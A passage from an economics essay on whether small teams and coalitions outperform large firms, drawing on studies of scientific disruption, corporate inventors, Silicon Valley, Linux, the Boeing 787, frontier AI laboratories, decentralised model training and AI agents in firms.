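Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), where they show that the new measure labels almost all important work as disruptive. Of 511 Nobel papers, 107 have a negative *D*, and 106 of those have a positive score on the new measure. One of them extended an earlier experiment from rubidium to sodium, which looks much more like development than disruption. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself cannot produce a negative score, so a long list of little-cited references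 raises the average. Long reference lists may therefore bias the new measure towards large teams, just as they may have biased the old one against them.

Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equal numbers of references. Those by several authors were more likely than solo papers to be in the lowest 5% of *D*, which means they strongly developed existing work. This is good evidence that large teams do more development, but showing that small teams do more disruption would require a similar comparison of the highest scores. An earlier defence, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), reported that the negative link remains after accounting for reference lists, and that small teams' work may take a decade or more to gain recognition. However, the reversal Huang and Xie found appears even when they count citations over 30 years, so short observation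 periods can't explain it.

Whether small scientific teams write more disruptive papers is therefore an open question again. Huang and Xie did not test patents or software. Both sides also measure disruption per paper rather than per person. If a six-person paper takes each author as long as a solo paper would, the team has to be six times as likely as a solo author to produce a breakthrough to match six people working alone.

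### Inventors in large companies

Evidence from companies is more consistent, though it is less clearly about the number of people. In *Firm Boundaries Matter*, Amit Seru (2014) compared companies bought by conglomerates in a different line of business with companies whose planned takeovers had fallen through for reasons unrelated to their research. The acquired companies went on to produce fewer and less novel patents, judging by citations, mainly because the inventors who stayed produced less, not because the best ones left.

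Comparing completed and failed takeovers deals with much of the selection problem, since buyers had chosen the companies in both groups. The decline was also larger where head office moved money between divisions more actively, as expected if managers had to compete for budgets or could not count on keeping the returns from their ideas. Conglomerates with more novel research tended to let divisions control their own research budgets. The main weakness is that patents miss inventions that companies keep secret. The takeovers also changed who controlled the research budget as well as how many people worked together, so the study tests a certain kind of ownership rather than size itself.

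Ufuk Akcigit and Nathan Goldschlag (2023), in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?*, followed the careers of more than 760,000 American inventors. Those who joined a large, established company earned 12.6% more than those who joined a young one, but their inventive output was 6% to 11% lower. Poor coordination alone would not easily explain why large companies pay more for inventors who then produce less. Akcigit and Goldschlag argue that a dominant company can gain by hiring someone whose idea threatens its products and then leaving the idea unused. In that case the lost output reflects market power, and better coordination would not restore it. Some of the difference may also arise because inventors who want a steadier life choose large employers.

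### Size, age and luck

The established companies in that study were old as well as large, and the same is true of many firms in other comparisons. Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2013), in *Who Creates Jobs?*, used records of nearly all private American employers to separate the effects of age and size. Small firms seemed to grow faster, but among firms of the same age, size had no systematic relation to growth. The apparent advantage of small firms had come from young firms, most of which are small. Canbäck used a company's age as one of his measures of insularity, which is a reason to doubt that his link between insularity and slow growth is evidence about size.

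Small groups are also more likely to have extreme results by luck alone. Suppose individual output has the same average everywhere and a standard deviation of 50% of that average. Average output per person then has a standard deviation of 25% across four-person teams and 5% across teams of a hundred. Both the best and the worst teams in any ranking by output per person will therefore mostly be small. People mostly hear about and remember the successes, so they could list brilliant small teams even if size made no difference.

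### Output per person, total output and novelty

Small teams appear to produce more per person than large ones when people work on one shared product, as in the larger open-source projects and, less certainly, the soap experiment. Small firms, however, produce less per person on average than large firms. Both findings can hold because a large firm can consist of many small teams, and its productivity is partly due to machinery, better management and the fact that good firms grow.

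In nearly all the team studies, large groups produce more in total than small ones, but usually less per person, as in Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiment.

The evidence on novelty is weaker. The best of it is Seru's comparison, which supports keeping inventive work out of a distant head office's control. An organisation can do this without small teams, and the measurements of scientific papers don't settle whether small teams would help.

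None of these studies directly tests a coalition, which would require comparing one large group with several small ones that do the same job together. By Gote and colleagues' estimates, two teams of 20 would write 28% to 43% more code between them than one team of 40. But the two teams would still have to work together, and the estimates don't include the effort this would take.

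## Where have small groups won, and where have they lost?

Case histories reflect the effort separate groups spend working together, but they can't control for every other factor. Four are well documented: Silicon Valley's electronics firms, the Linux operating system, Boeing's 787 airliner, and the competition to build the most capable AI models. They differ in how easily the participants could divide the task and in who set the interfaces between the parts. In each case, factors other than coordination costs could also explain the outcome.

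### Silicon Valley and Route 128

In the 1970s, the American electronics industry had two famous centres, Silicon Valley in California and Route 128, a ring road around Boston. They had similar numbers of technology jobs in 1975. By 1990, Silicon Valley's producers were exporting more than $11 billion of electronics a year, almost a third of the national total, while Route 128's producers were exporting $4.6 billion, according to *Regional Networks and Industrial Adaptation*. Of the country's 100 fastest-growing electronics companies, 39 were in Silicon Valley and four were on Route 128.

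In *Regional Advantage* (1996), AnnaLee Saxenian attributes the difference to how the two regions organised their work. The corporations that dominated Route 128 did most of their design and manufacturing themselves. A typical Silicon Valley company did one or two stages and combined its work with that of other specialists. The Los Angeles Times' *A Cultural Difference With Bottom-Line Effects* describes how Silicon Valley engineers also moved between companies or started new ones, which spread technical knowledge and created informal business links.

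Apollo and Sun both made workstations, powerful desktop computers for engineers. Apollo started near Boston in 1980 and used its own operating system and network. Sun started in Silicon Valley two years later, built its machines from parts anyone could buy, and used a version of Unix, an operating system many engineers already knew. Others had already defined the interfaces for the parts and for Unix, so Sun had less to design and fewer people to consult. Sun overtook Apollo within a few years, and Hewlett-Packard bought Apollo in 1989.

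A rival explanation is employment law. California's courts refuse to enforce most non-compete clauses, which bar a departing employee from working for a competitor, while Massachusetts enforced them. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule, more than local culture, let Californian engineers change jobs so freely. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that computer workers changed employers unusually often both in Silicon Valley and elsewhere in California, as one would expect if Gilson is right. But it found no similar difference in other industries, which the law also covers.

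The two regions also made different things. Route 128's biggest companies sold minicomputers, cabinet-sized machines that lost their market to workstations and personal computers in the 1980s. Silicon Valley had grown around chips. Kenney and von Burg (1999), in *Technology, Entrepreneurship and Path Dependence*, argue that chips go into so many products that engineers had far more opportunities to start companies. On this view, the network of small firms grew out of the chip industry and was not the original cause of the region's success. By 1990, Southern California and Texas had also overtaken Route 128 in fast-growing electronics firms, so part of the gap reflects trouble in Massachusetts.

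Many of the winners were not small either. The 100 fastest-growing companies included Sun, Apple, Intel and Hewlett-Packard, each with sales in the billions. The case is reasonable evidence that standard parts and mobile engineers make it easier for firms to deal with each other (a low *D*), but weaker evidence that the firms should be small, since large companies can buy from specialists too.

### Linux and the companies that write it

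Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, began writing the Linux kernel in 1991. Linux Magazine's *Kernel Statistics* lists 389 developers for version 2.6.11, released in 2005, and 1,150 for version 2.6.30, released four years later. Corbet (2026) counted a record 2,141 for version 6.19, released in February 2026. They made 14,344 changes in about ten weeks, and 333 of the developers had never contributed before.

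Linux has replaced proprietary systems in some markets, but Windows remains far ahead on desktop computers. Linux has run all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers since 2017, and it also runs Android phones and a large share of servers. Sun, which had beaten Apollo with standard parts, later lost much of its server business to cheap machines running Linux.

Work on the Linux kernel was unusually easy to divide. Much of the kernel consists of drivers, programs that each operate one kind of device, and the author of a printer driver rarely needs to talk to the author of a network driver. The Unix design already specified how applications would communicate with the kernel, so Torvalds was rebuilding something known. Interfaces inside the kernel change, but anyone who changes one is expected to repair all the code that relies on it, which is workable because the project keeps its drivers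 in one shared body of code.

Linux also has a hierarchy. Changes pass up a tree of maintainers to Torvalds, much as changes to Windows Vista passed up a tree of repositories. Torvalds can reject code, but he can't order anyone to write it. Checking code also takes effort, and according to LWN, just over half of the changes in version 6.16 carried a reviewer's name.

Most of the contributors have employers. LWN counted 209 companies and other organisations behind version 6.16, and Intel made the largest share of changes, 11.3%. In version 7.0, people known to have no employer made only 4.2% of the changes, and people whose affiliation is unknown made another 11.7%. Consultants and people with identified employers made the remaining 84% or so. Five companies (Intel, Google, AMD, Red Hat and Qualcomm) accounted for 37% of the total.

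Linux is therefore a real coalition, since nobody can give orders to both Intel and AMD, but it is mostly a coalition of large firms. Each has a private reason to contribute. AMD wants Linux to work well on its own chips, and it gains from that work even if competitors contribute nothing, just as the biggest shipping company in Olson's example gains from a lighthouse even if it builds it alone. Benkler's picture of volunteers who choose small jobs in their spare time fits the project's early years better than its present.

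Linux also benefited from being free and from good timing. Between 1992 and 1994, a lawsuit over ownership of the code held back a free version of Unix from Berkeley, just as Linux was gaining users. IBM later backed Linux too, announcing in 2000 that it would spend $1 billion on it the following year. Another free kernel, the GNU Hurd, had started in 1990 with the same licence and an even more modular design but never came into wide use, so an open licence and separable parts were evidently not enough by themselves.

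### Boeing's 787

Boeing normally gave its suppliers finished designs to build from. For the 787, launched in 2004, it asked them to design whole sections of the aircraft as well as build them, at 135 sites in two dozen countries (*It's time to rethink Boeing's global manufacturing approach*, Aerospace Manufacturing and Design). Tang and Zimmerman (2009), in *Managing New Product Development and Supply Chain Risks*, report that Boeing hoped this would cut development time from six years to four and development costs from $10 billion to $6 billion.

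The first 787 reached an airline in September 2011, more than three years late. Some Wall Street analysts put the cost at $12 billion to $18 billion more than the $5 billion Boeing had planned to invest, according to press reporting reposted on Daily Kos. Boeing had to compensate, support or buy out several partners. In 2009 it agreed to buy a South Carolina plant from one of them, Vought, to regain control of the supply chain, according to Design News' *What's Causing Huge Delays for the Boeing 787 Dreamliner?* (2009). Jim Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, later said the company had spent much more on recovering than it would have spent on keeping the key technologies closer to home.

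An aircraft is harder to divide than a kernel. A wing and a fuselage must fit each other exactly, and the whole aircraft has to meet limits on weight and strength. The airliner was also made largely of carbon-fibre composite, and the suppliers were designing their sections at the same time, so they had no finished design to copy and the interfaces were still changing.

Final assembly is also a weak-link task. If 50 main suppliers each had a 98% chance of delivering on time, all 50 would do so only 36% of the time. The contracts made this worse, according to Tang and Zimmerman. Boeing would repay partners' development costs only once it delivered aircraft, so a supplier gained little by finishing before the slowest one.

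Kotha and Srikanth (2013), in *Managing a Global Partnership Model*, studied how Boeing brought the parts together. They emphasise visibility: Boeing had to find out what its partners were doing and what they knew, and persuade them to make this easier to see. A later study led by Michael Pecht, summarised in CALCE's *Lessons from Boeing's 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX*, uses transaction-cost economics and reaches the harsher conclusion that outsourcing made coordination more complex and gave suppliers room to act opportunistically.

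Not all of the overrun came from outsourcing, because the new materials would have caused trouble in any factory. But outsourcing was supposed to save about $4 billion, so it would have wiped out that saving if it caused even a third of the lowest estimate of the overrun. Airbus is a useful comparison, since it did more of its design within one company. It delivered its first A380 well over a year late in 2007, partly because engineers in Germany and France had used different versions of their design software and the wiring didn't fit. A common employer did not prevent that mistake. (Airbus had only become a single company in 2001.)

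The 787 is also weak evidence about small groups, because its main partners included large manufacturers such as Mitsubishi and Kawasaki. It does show how high *D* can be when a coalition shares work that can't be divided into independent parts.

### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft's computers

In November 2022, OpenAI, a company of a few hundred people, released the chatbot ChatGPT before Google had offered the public anything comparable. Google's parent company had about 190,000 employees. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind such chatbots, in 2017, and by 2021 Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA. OpenAI had about 200 people when it built its next major model, GPT-4, according to *Death by a Thousand Meetings*, a 2023 essay from Strange Loop Canon.

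Coordination may explain part of Google's delay. Two of its laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, worked on similar models separately, and a public chatbot would affect search, advertising and the company's reputation. But Google might have waited even without coordination costs, because it had more to lose than OpenAI did. False answers could damage people's trust in its search engine, and good answers could reduce clicks on advertisements.

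Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 and released its Gemini models that December. Strange Loop Canon called large companies' response to generative AI the fastest its author had seen, and credited this speed to small teams that had both freedom and a large firm's resources.

OpenAI also had such resources. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and by 2020 had built it a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in training. Google was therefore competing with a small laboratory that used another large company's machines.

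This division of labour works because the interface is simple. A laboratory can rent a certain number of chips for a certain number of months, and the owner needs to know little about the model the laboratory trains on them. Renting gives a small company much of a large firm's scale advantage (*S*), but raises its *D*.

### DeepSeek and the advantage of following

DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by the founder of a hedge fund, showed that a small laboratory could come close to the leaders with far less computing. It had fewer than 200 staff, according to press reports in early 2025. Training its R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations a chip performs), compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, the OpenAI model it rivalled. These figures come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which also warns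 that many claims about R1's low cost are exaggerated. The often-quoted $5.6 million, for example, covers only the final training run of an earlier DeepSeek model, not the research behind it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, asks whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. Such laboratories could invent better methods, but richer ones can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Laboratories with less compute could also copy published or leaked ideas, but richer laboratories copy too, and if a laboratory takes three months to train a model using those ideas, the leaders have three more months to advance.

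The most promising method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In DeepSeek's own tests on a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8%. After training on R1's answers, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of tasks several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

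Some later results are more favourable to the followers. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It scored slightly higher on an index of overall capability than xAI's Grok 4, which came out about six months earlier and took roughly 86 times as much compute. The Grok figure is speculative and Grok was probably inefficient for its size, so the ratio overstates what followers can usually save, but matching a known result still takes much less compute than achieving it first.

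DeepSeek and Moonshot are companies with a boss rather than coalitions, so their success is evidence that a small firm can compete. Part of their savings came from ideas that larger laboratories had already paid to develop.

### Meta tries a smaller team

Meta had the money and the chips, but its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025. That summer it bought 49% of the data company Scale AI for about $14 billion, hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and put its AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta split the labs into four groups in August. In October it cut about 600 jobs from them, but none from the group that builds the main models. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

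In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, which came close to the leading models. The table gives scores from Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests.

| Developer | Model | Released | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.2 | 155.4 to 165.8 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 | 154.4 to 164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.2 | 153.1 to 164.1 |
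| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 | 151.5 to 163.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |

Faster decisions by a smaller group could explain Meta's recovery, but new leadership, enormous pay offers to researchers and continued chip purchases could explain it equally well. Nobody can tell from one reorganisation which of these mattered.

By spring 2026, the intervals for Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped almost completely, so the small companies' early lead over the giants had largely disappeared. That lead may have returned since. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave OpenAI and Anthropic equal scores in late November and described the frontier as a two-horse race, though this is one commentator's judgement.

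### Coalitions that train models

Real coalitions have stayed much further from the frontier. The largest early attempt was BigScience, in which the company Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 volunteer researchers to build a language model called BLOOM. They divided up choosing texts, checking licences and designing tests, which people in different places could do separately, but the training took place on a single French public supercomputer between March and July 2022.

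BigScience trained BLOOM with roughly 2% of the compute used for GPT-4, the leading model of its day, which OpenAI finished training that summer. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and trained on about 366 billion tokens (pieces of text). Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the product of those two numbers, which gives 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP for BLOOM. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵. BLOOM matched the size of GPT-3, from 2020, and worked in many more languages, but it was far less capable than GPT-4.

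Other groups try to do without a central machine. In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process some of the data and must combine their updates before they continue. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a simple version of the method would take 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 over connections that upload 60 megabits per second.

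The main solution is to communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before all of them combine their changes. This cuts the data they send by a factor of 500, with only a small loss of quality. Participants can also round off the numbers they send, or send only the largest changes.

These runs give an unusually direct measure of coordination cost. During the training of INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model, participants worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes, or 16% of the total, combining results. Larger groups also learn less efficiently. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If this pattern continued, each doubling of the group would raise the compute needed by about 14%, and a run with 10,000 participants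 would need six times as much compute as a centralised run.

Epoch AI considers training over the internet technically feasible even at the scale of frontier models. The harder problem is finding enough chips. By the end of 2025, the largest training runs of this kind had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models, and the largest active network was about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, would score about 98 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4, from March 2023.

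The computing power used to train AI models over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, internet training runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long and doesn't expect them to catch up this decade. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. At that speed, 100 days of computing would be enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4.

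Better methods for training across distances help large companies as well as coalitions. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes volunteers on the internet from large companies that spread one run across several of their own data centres. The companies have fast private cables and don't need to persuade anyone to join. As with Coase's telephone, easier communication can favour either large organisations or small coalitions. Prime Intellect itself trained its later model INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

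### How far behind are open models?

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are much closer to the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, compared with its earlier estimate of three months for 2023 to 2025. For each day, Epoch AI measured the time back to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. If the open model must score higher than the leading model, the lag is six months.

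The gap between open and closed models may be larger than the index shows. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and the index leaves out models that closed laboratories haven't released. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Tests of cyber skills also give somewhat longer lags. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put open models 4 to 7 months behind, down from an earlier estimate of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag at 6 to 7 months in October.

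Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, renewed the argument about whether open models had caught up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests that Moonshot published itself. Open models compete better on price. In *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer says that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

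These lags don't measure the disadvantage of being a coalition, because most leading open models come from single companies, including giants such as Alibaba, and a company can switch between open and closed releases, as Meta did. INTELLECT-1 is a better indication of what a coalition without a central machine has achieved.

### Did the successful laboratories stay small or independent?

OpenAI and Anthropic did not stay small. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in early 2026, more than twenty times as many as when it built GPT-4, and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*. The figures come from unnamed sources quoted in the *Financial Times*. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as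 Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

Both have few employees for their revenue because they spend so heavily on machines. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on staff and $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, estimates that at least two thirds of the compute went to training, research and internal use rather than to customers. Much of both companies' output depends on chips, so output per person is a poor way to compare them with small teams elsewhere.

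Most of those chips are in large firms' data centres. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is about $51 million per employee, paid over many years. Estimates of all its commitments run much higher, up to $807 billion, but they mix fixed and possible spending, and Anthropic has not published a total, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

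This is how *D* applies to a laboratory that rents its computing capacity. The three cloud companies also brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, for a fee. They are both investors in Anthropic and its competitors, and Anthropic warns in the filing that they can see its prices and could favour their own models. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for the capacity while its customers can leave at any time, a risk like that of a supplier with a specialised mould.

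The suppliers also gain from the arrangement. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and holds roughly 9% of it, much as General Motors once bought a small part of Teknowledge instead of the whole company. The large firms would also be hard to replace, given how much they spend. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the capital spending of the biggest data-centre owners at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on course for $770 billion over the year.

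Small laboratories could move ahead of much larger companies while the important work depended on ideas and fast decisions and someone else supplied the machines. As training runs became more expensive, the leading laboratories had to become large companies themselves or rely on existing ones.

### Which cases people remember

Famous examples give a misleading impression of how often small groups win. If ten large firms each have a 30% chance of a breakthrough and 1,000 small firms each have a 1% chance, then on average three large firms and ten small ones will succeed. Small firms would make up about 77% of a list of the winners, even though each had one-thirtieth of a large firm's chance of success.

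People remember OpenAI's start more often than those of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, three small, well-funded AI laboratories with respected founders. In 2024, the founders and many of the staff left for Microsoft, Amazon and Google respectively. Linux is likewise better remembered than the Hurd. The comparison of Silicon Valley with Route 128 covers only two places, and *Silicon Valley and Route 128* (2013) refers readers to a broader survey, *High Tech America*, for the variety of high-tech regions.

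People choose examples of failed giants in the same way. Strange Loop Canon uses General Motors, Sears and IBM to illustrate the harm bureaucracy does, but nobody writes about most of the small car makers and shops that closed in the same decades. The 787 example is biased in the opposite direction, because aircraft makers have always bought parts from outside suppliers and it rarely makes the news when the parts fit.

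A fairer test would include every group that started, or rest on a prediction made before the result was known. The Boeing 787 comes closest. In 2001, three years before the aircraft's launch, the Boeing engineer John Hart-Smith warned colleagues in a paper that heavy outsourcing would pass the profits to suppliers and leave Boeing with the cost of making ill-fitting parts work together.

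## Will AI agents remove the cost of scale?

Many of the costs that limit large firms arise because employees want promotions, misread instructions and can handle only a limited amount of information at once. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, may not share all of these limits. If agents make large firms cheaper to run, *L* falls and coalitions become less attractive. But agents could also make it cheaper for separate firms to deal with each other, which would lower *D*.

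### Workers who all want the same thing

Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AI could remove most of the costs that stop firms from growing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do any mental work a person can. If every worker in a company were a copy of the same AGI and tried to do what the chief executive wants, none would idle, lobby for a budget or hide bad news, so the company would need no inspectors or bonus schemes. A division's manager could tell head office what local buyers want without exaggerating, unlike the managers in the model by Alonso and colleagues.

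The benefits of size would remain. Dai's examples are spreading fixed costs, products that become more useful as more people use them, and the savings when monopolies in different industries merge and stop overcharging each other, a problem close to the one Cournot described. With few coordination costs to offset these benefits, companies could grow much larger. Looking only at output, Dai saw no reason copies of one AGI should not run the whole economy, and he thought some governments might try this to outcompete other countries. Nick Bostrom had made part of the same argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), pointing out that an AI system would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire.

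Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the main problem might be complexity rather than disloyalty. When he worked in large companies, his aims didn't conflict with theirs, but the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand. Explaining such a plan could take a lot of effort even if every worker were perfectly loyal. He also noted that the argument fails if a company uses many specialised AI services, because services built for different tasks may have conflicting aims.

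Dai replied, using an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, that each division could run like a separate company, with the chief executive stepping in only for the rare gains from coordinating them. This is selective intervention, which Williamson thought firms could not sustain because head office would break its promise to leave a division's profits alone. Managers who don't want the profits for themselves don't need that promise, so Dai's reply works if the copies share one aim.

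Shah then objected that divisions of one giant firm no longer face competitors, so it is harder to tell which of them work well. Dai thought separate profit figures would show this. Shah pointed out that the figures would help little if each division were the only supplier in its field, since the firm would have no replacement. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting interests cost firms more than other coordination problems do. Dai still had one doubt, because Hanson had written that even people with identical values can coordinate badly, but Dai could not find where Hanson had explained why.

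### A copied chief executive

Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company run by AI agents in *What fully automated firms will look like*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 employees himself, but copies of an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and handle every negotiation. A central copy would absorb what the others learned. The copies would exchange internal representations instead of words, so Patel expects almost no miscommunication. In Williamson's model, a small rise in the share of intentions that survives each layer of management was enough to remove any practical limit on a firm's size, so the copies could make a difference even if they communicated imperfectly.

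Patel still doubts that one firm would take over the economy. A firm needs profits and losses as an outside test of its plans, and one that grows too large may drift away from market demand. He also expects a worse conflict of interest at the top, because AI managers would know everything about the company while its shareholders would know as little as they do now. He is only 25% sure that his picture is roughly right. Patel relies on Coase for the claim that firms grow when their internal costs fall, but Coase compared those costs with the cost of using the market, which AI may also reduce.

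### The knowledge of the person on the spot

In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. A shopkeeper may know which customer always wants peppermint ice cream, and much knowledge of this kind is hard to write down. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that head office can copy, and it lets head office process far more data.

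Their model asks who should own the branches of a business such as a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café works harder at learning local tastes, because she could still profit from that effort if she fell out with head office. A head office that owns all the cafés can coordinate them, which makes everyone's effort more valuable. Let *λ* be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of effort, and *α* the share of that value, before the multiplication, that a manager could obtain without head office. With two cafés, central ownership is certain to be better if

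*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

If a manager could obtain 20% alone, coordination has to make effort more than 60% more valuable. With *N* cafés, of which head office has the capacity to follow only *K*, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and the same 20%, *λ* would have to exceed 12 to justify central ownership if head office could follow ten cafés, but only 1.2 if it could follow all of them. AI that raises *K* therefore makes central ownership much easier to justify. But if the managers' knowledge can't be passed on, local ownership is always better in the model.

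Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in older technology. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies set when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. These examples show that information technology can centralise decisions, but they predate AI agents by decades.

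The chapter also gives reasons some decisions would stay local. AI often does poorly in rare situations with little data, the law may require a human decision, and some decisions can't wait for a distant reply (a signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars). Knowledge can also spread outwards from the centre, so an independent café could get the same forecasts as a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect centralisation to win where local decisions depend heavily on each other. But their model assumes managers can't form a group without head office, so it doesn't show how a coalition of independent cafés would do.

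### Cheaper contracts between firms

Agents may instead help coalitions more than they help large firms. A small company's agent could ask hundreds of suppliers for a price, draft a contract for each order and check every delivery. Coase listed these tasks as the costs of using the market, and people now spend working hours on them.

A fall in those costs isn't enough by itself. In the earlier invented example, the scale advantage was 12 and the coalition won by 4. If agents halve every coordination cost, the large firm's falls from 30 to 15, the members' from 8 to 4 and boundary dealings from 6 to 3. The coalition then saves 11 on internal coordination but loses 12 to scale and 3 to boundary dealings, so the large firm wins by 4. Cutting every coordination cost by the same proportion favours the large firm because its scale advantage stays the same.

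For coalitions to gain, *D* has to fall by more than the gap between *L* and *M* does. In the version of the example where the members had not settled their interfaces, dealings across their boundaries cost 12 and the coalition lost by 2. If agents cut that figure to 3 but reduce the large firm's internal costs only from 30 to 26, the coalition wins by 3.

AI could also reduce the scale advantage, *S*, because a small firm that rents a model gets the same expert help as a large one. But Patel expects data and other intellectual property to become more valuable once skilled labour is easy to copy, and large firms may own more of both.

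Dai's argument for giant firms relies on all the copies serving one principal, so it does not extend to contracts between firms. If a buyer and a supplier each use a copy of the same model, the copies still work for different people. Once the supplier has paid for a mould it can use only for that buyer, the buyer's agent has the same reason as a human buyer to demand a lower price. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* also mentions an earlier, more speculative idea of Dai's, that two AGIs with different goals could merge them into one and then act for both sides. A coalition that could do this would behave much like a single firm.

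Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, describe an arrangement closer to present technology. A user's agent passes parts of a task to agents run by separate software providers, without needing to understand their tools. But the providers have commercial reasons to share little information, and their agents may follow different safety standards. Such systems are also easier to manipulate than a single model, since one defective part can affect the rest.

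In most of the available experiments, all the agents share one task, so the results provide evidence about costs inside an organisation but little about *D*.

### More agents on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation, giving each the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent. The table shows how widely results varied around this average, with changes given relative to the single agent's success rate.

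| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best form of team | Worst form of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another searches company filings and a third considers the effect on operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although both were instantly available to every agent, and only the third agent did necessary work.

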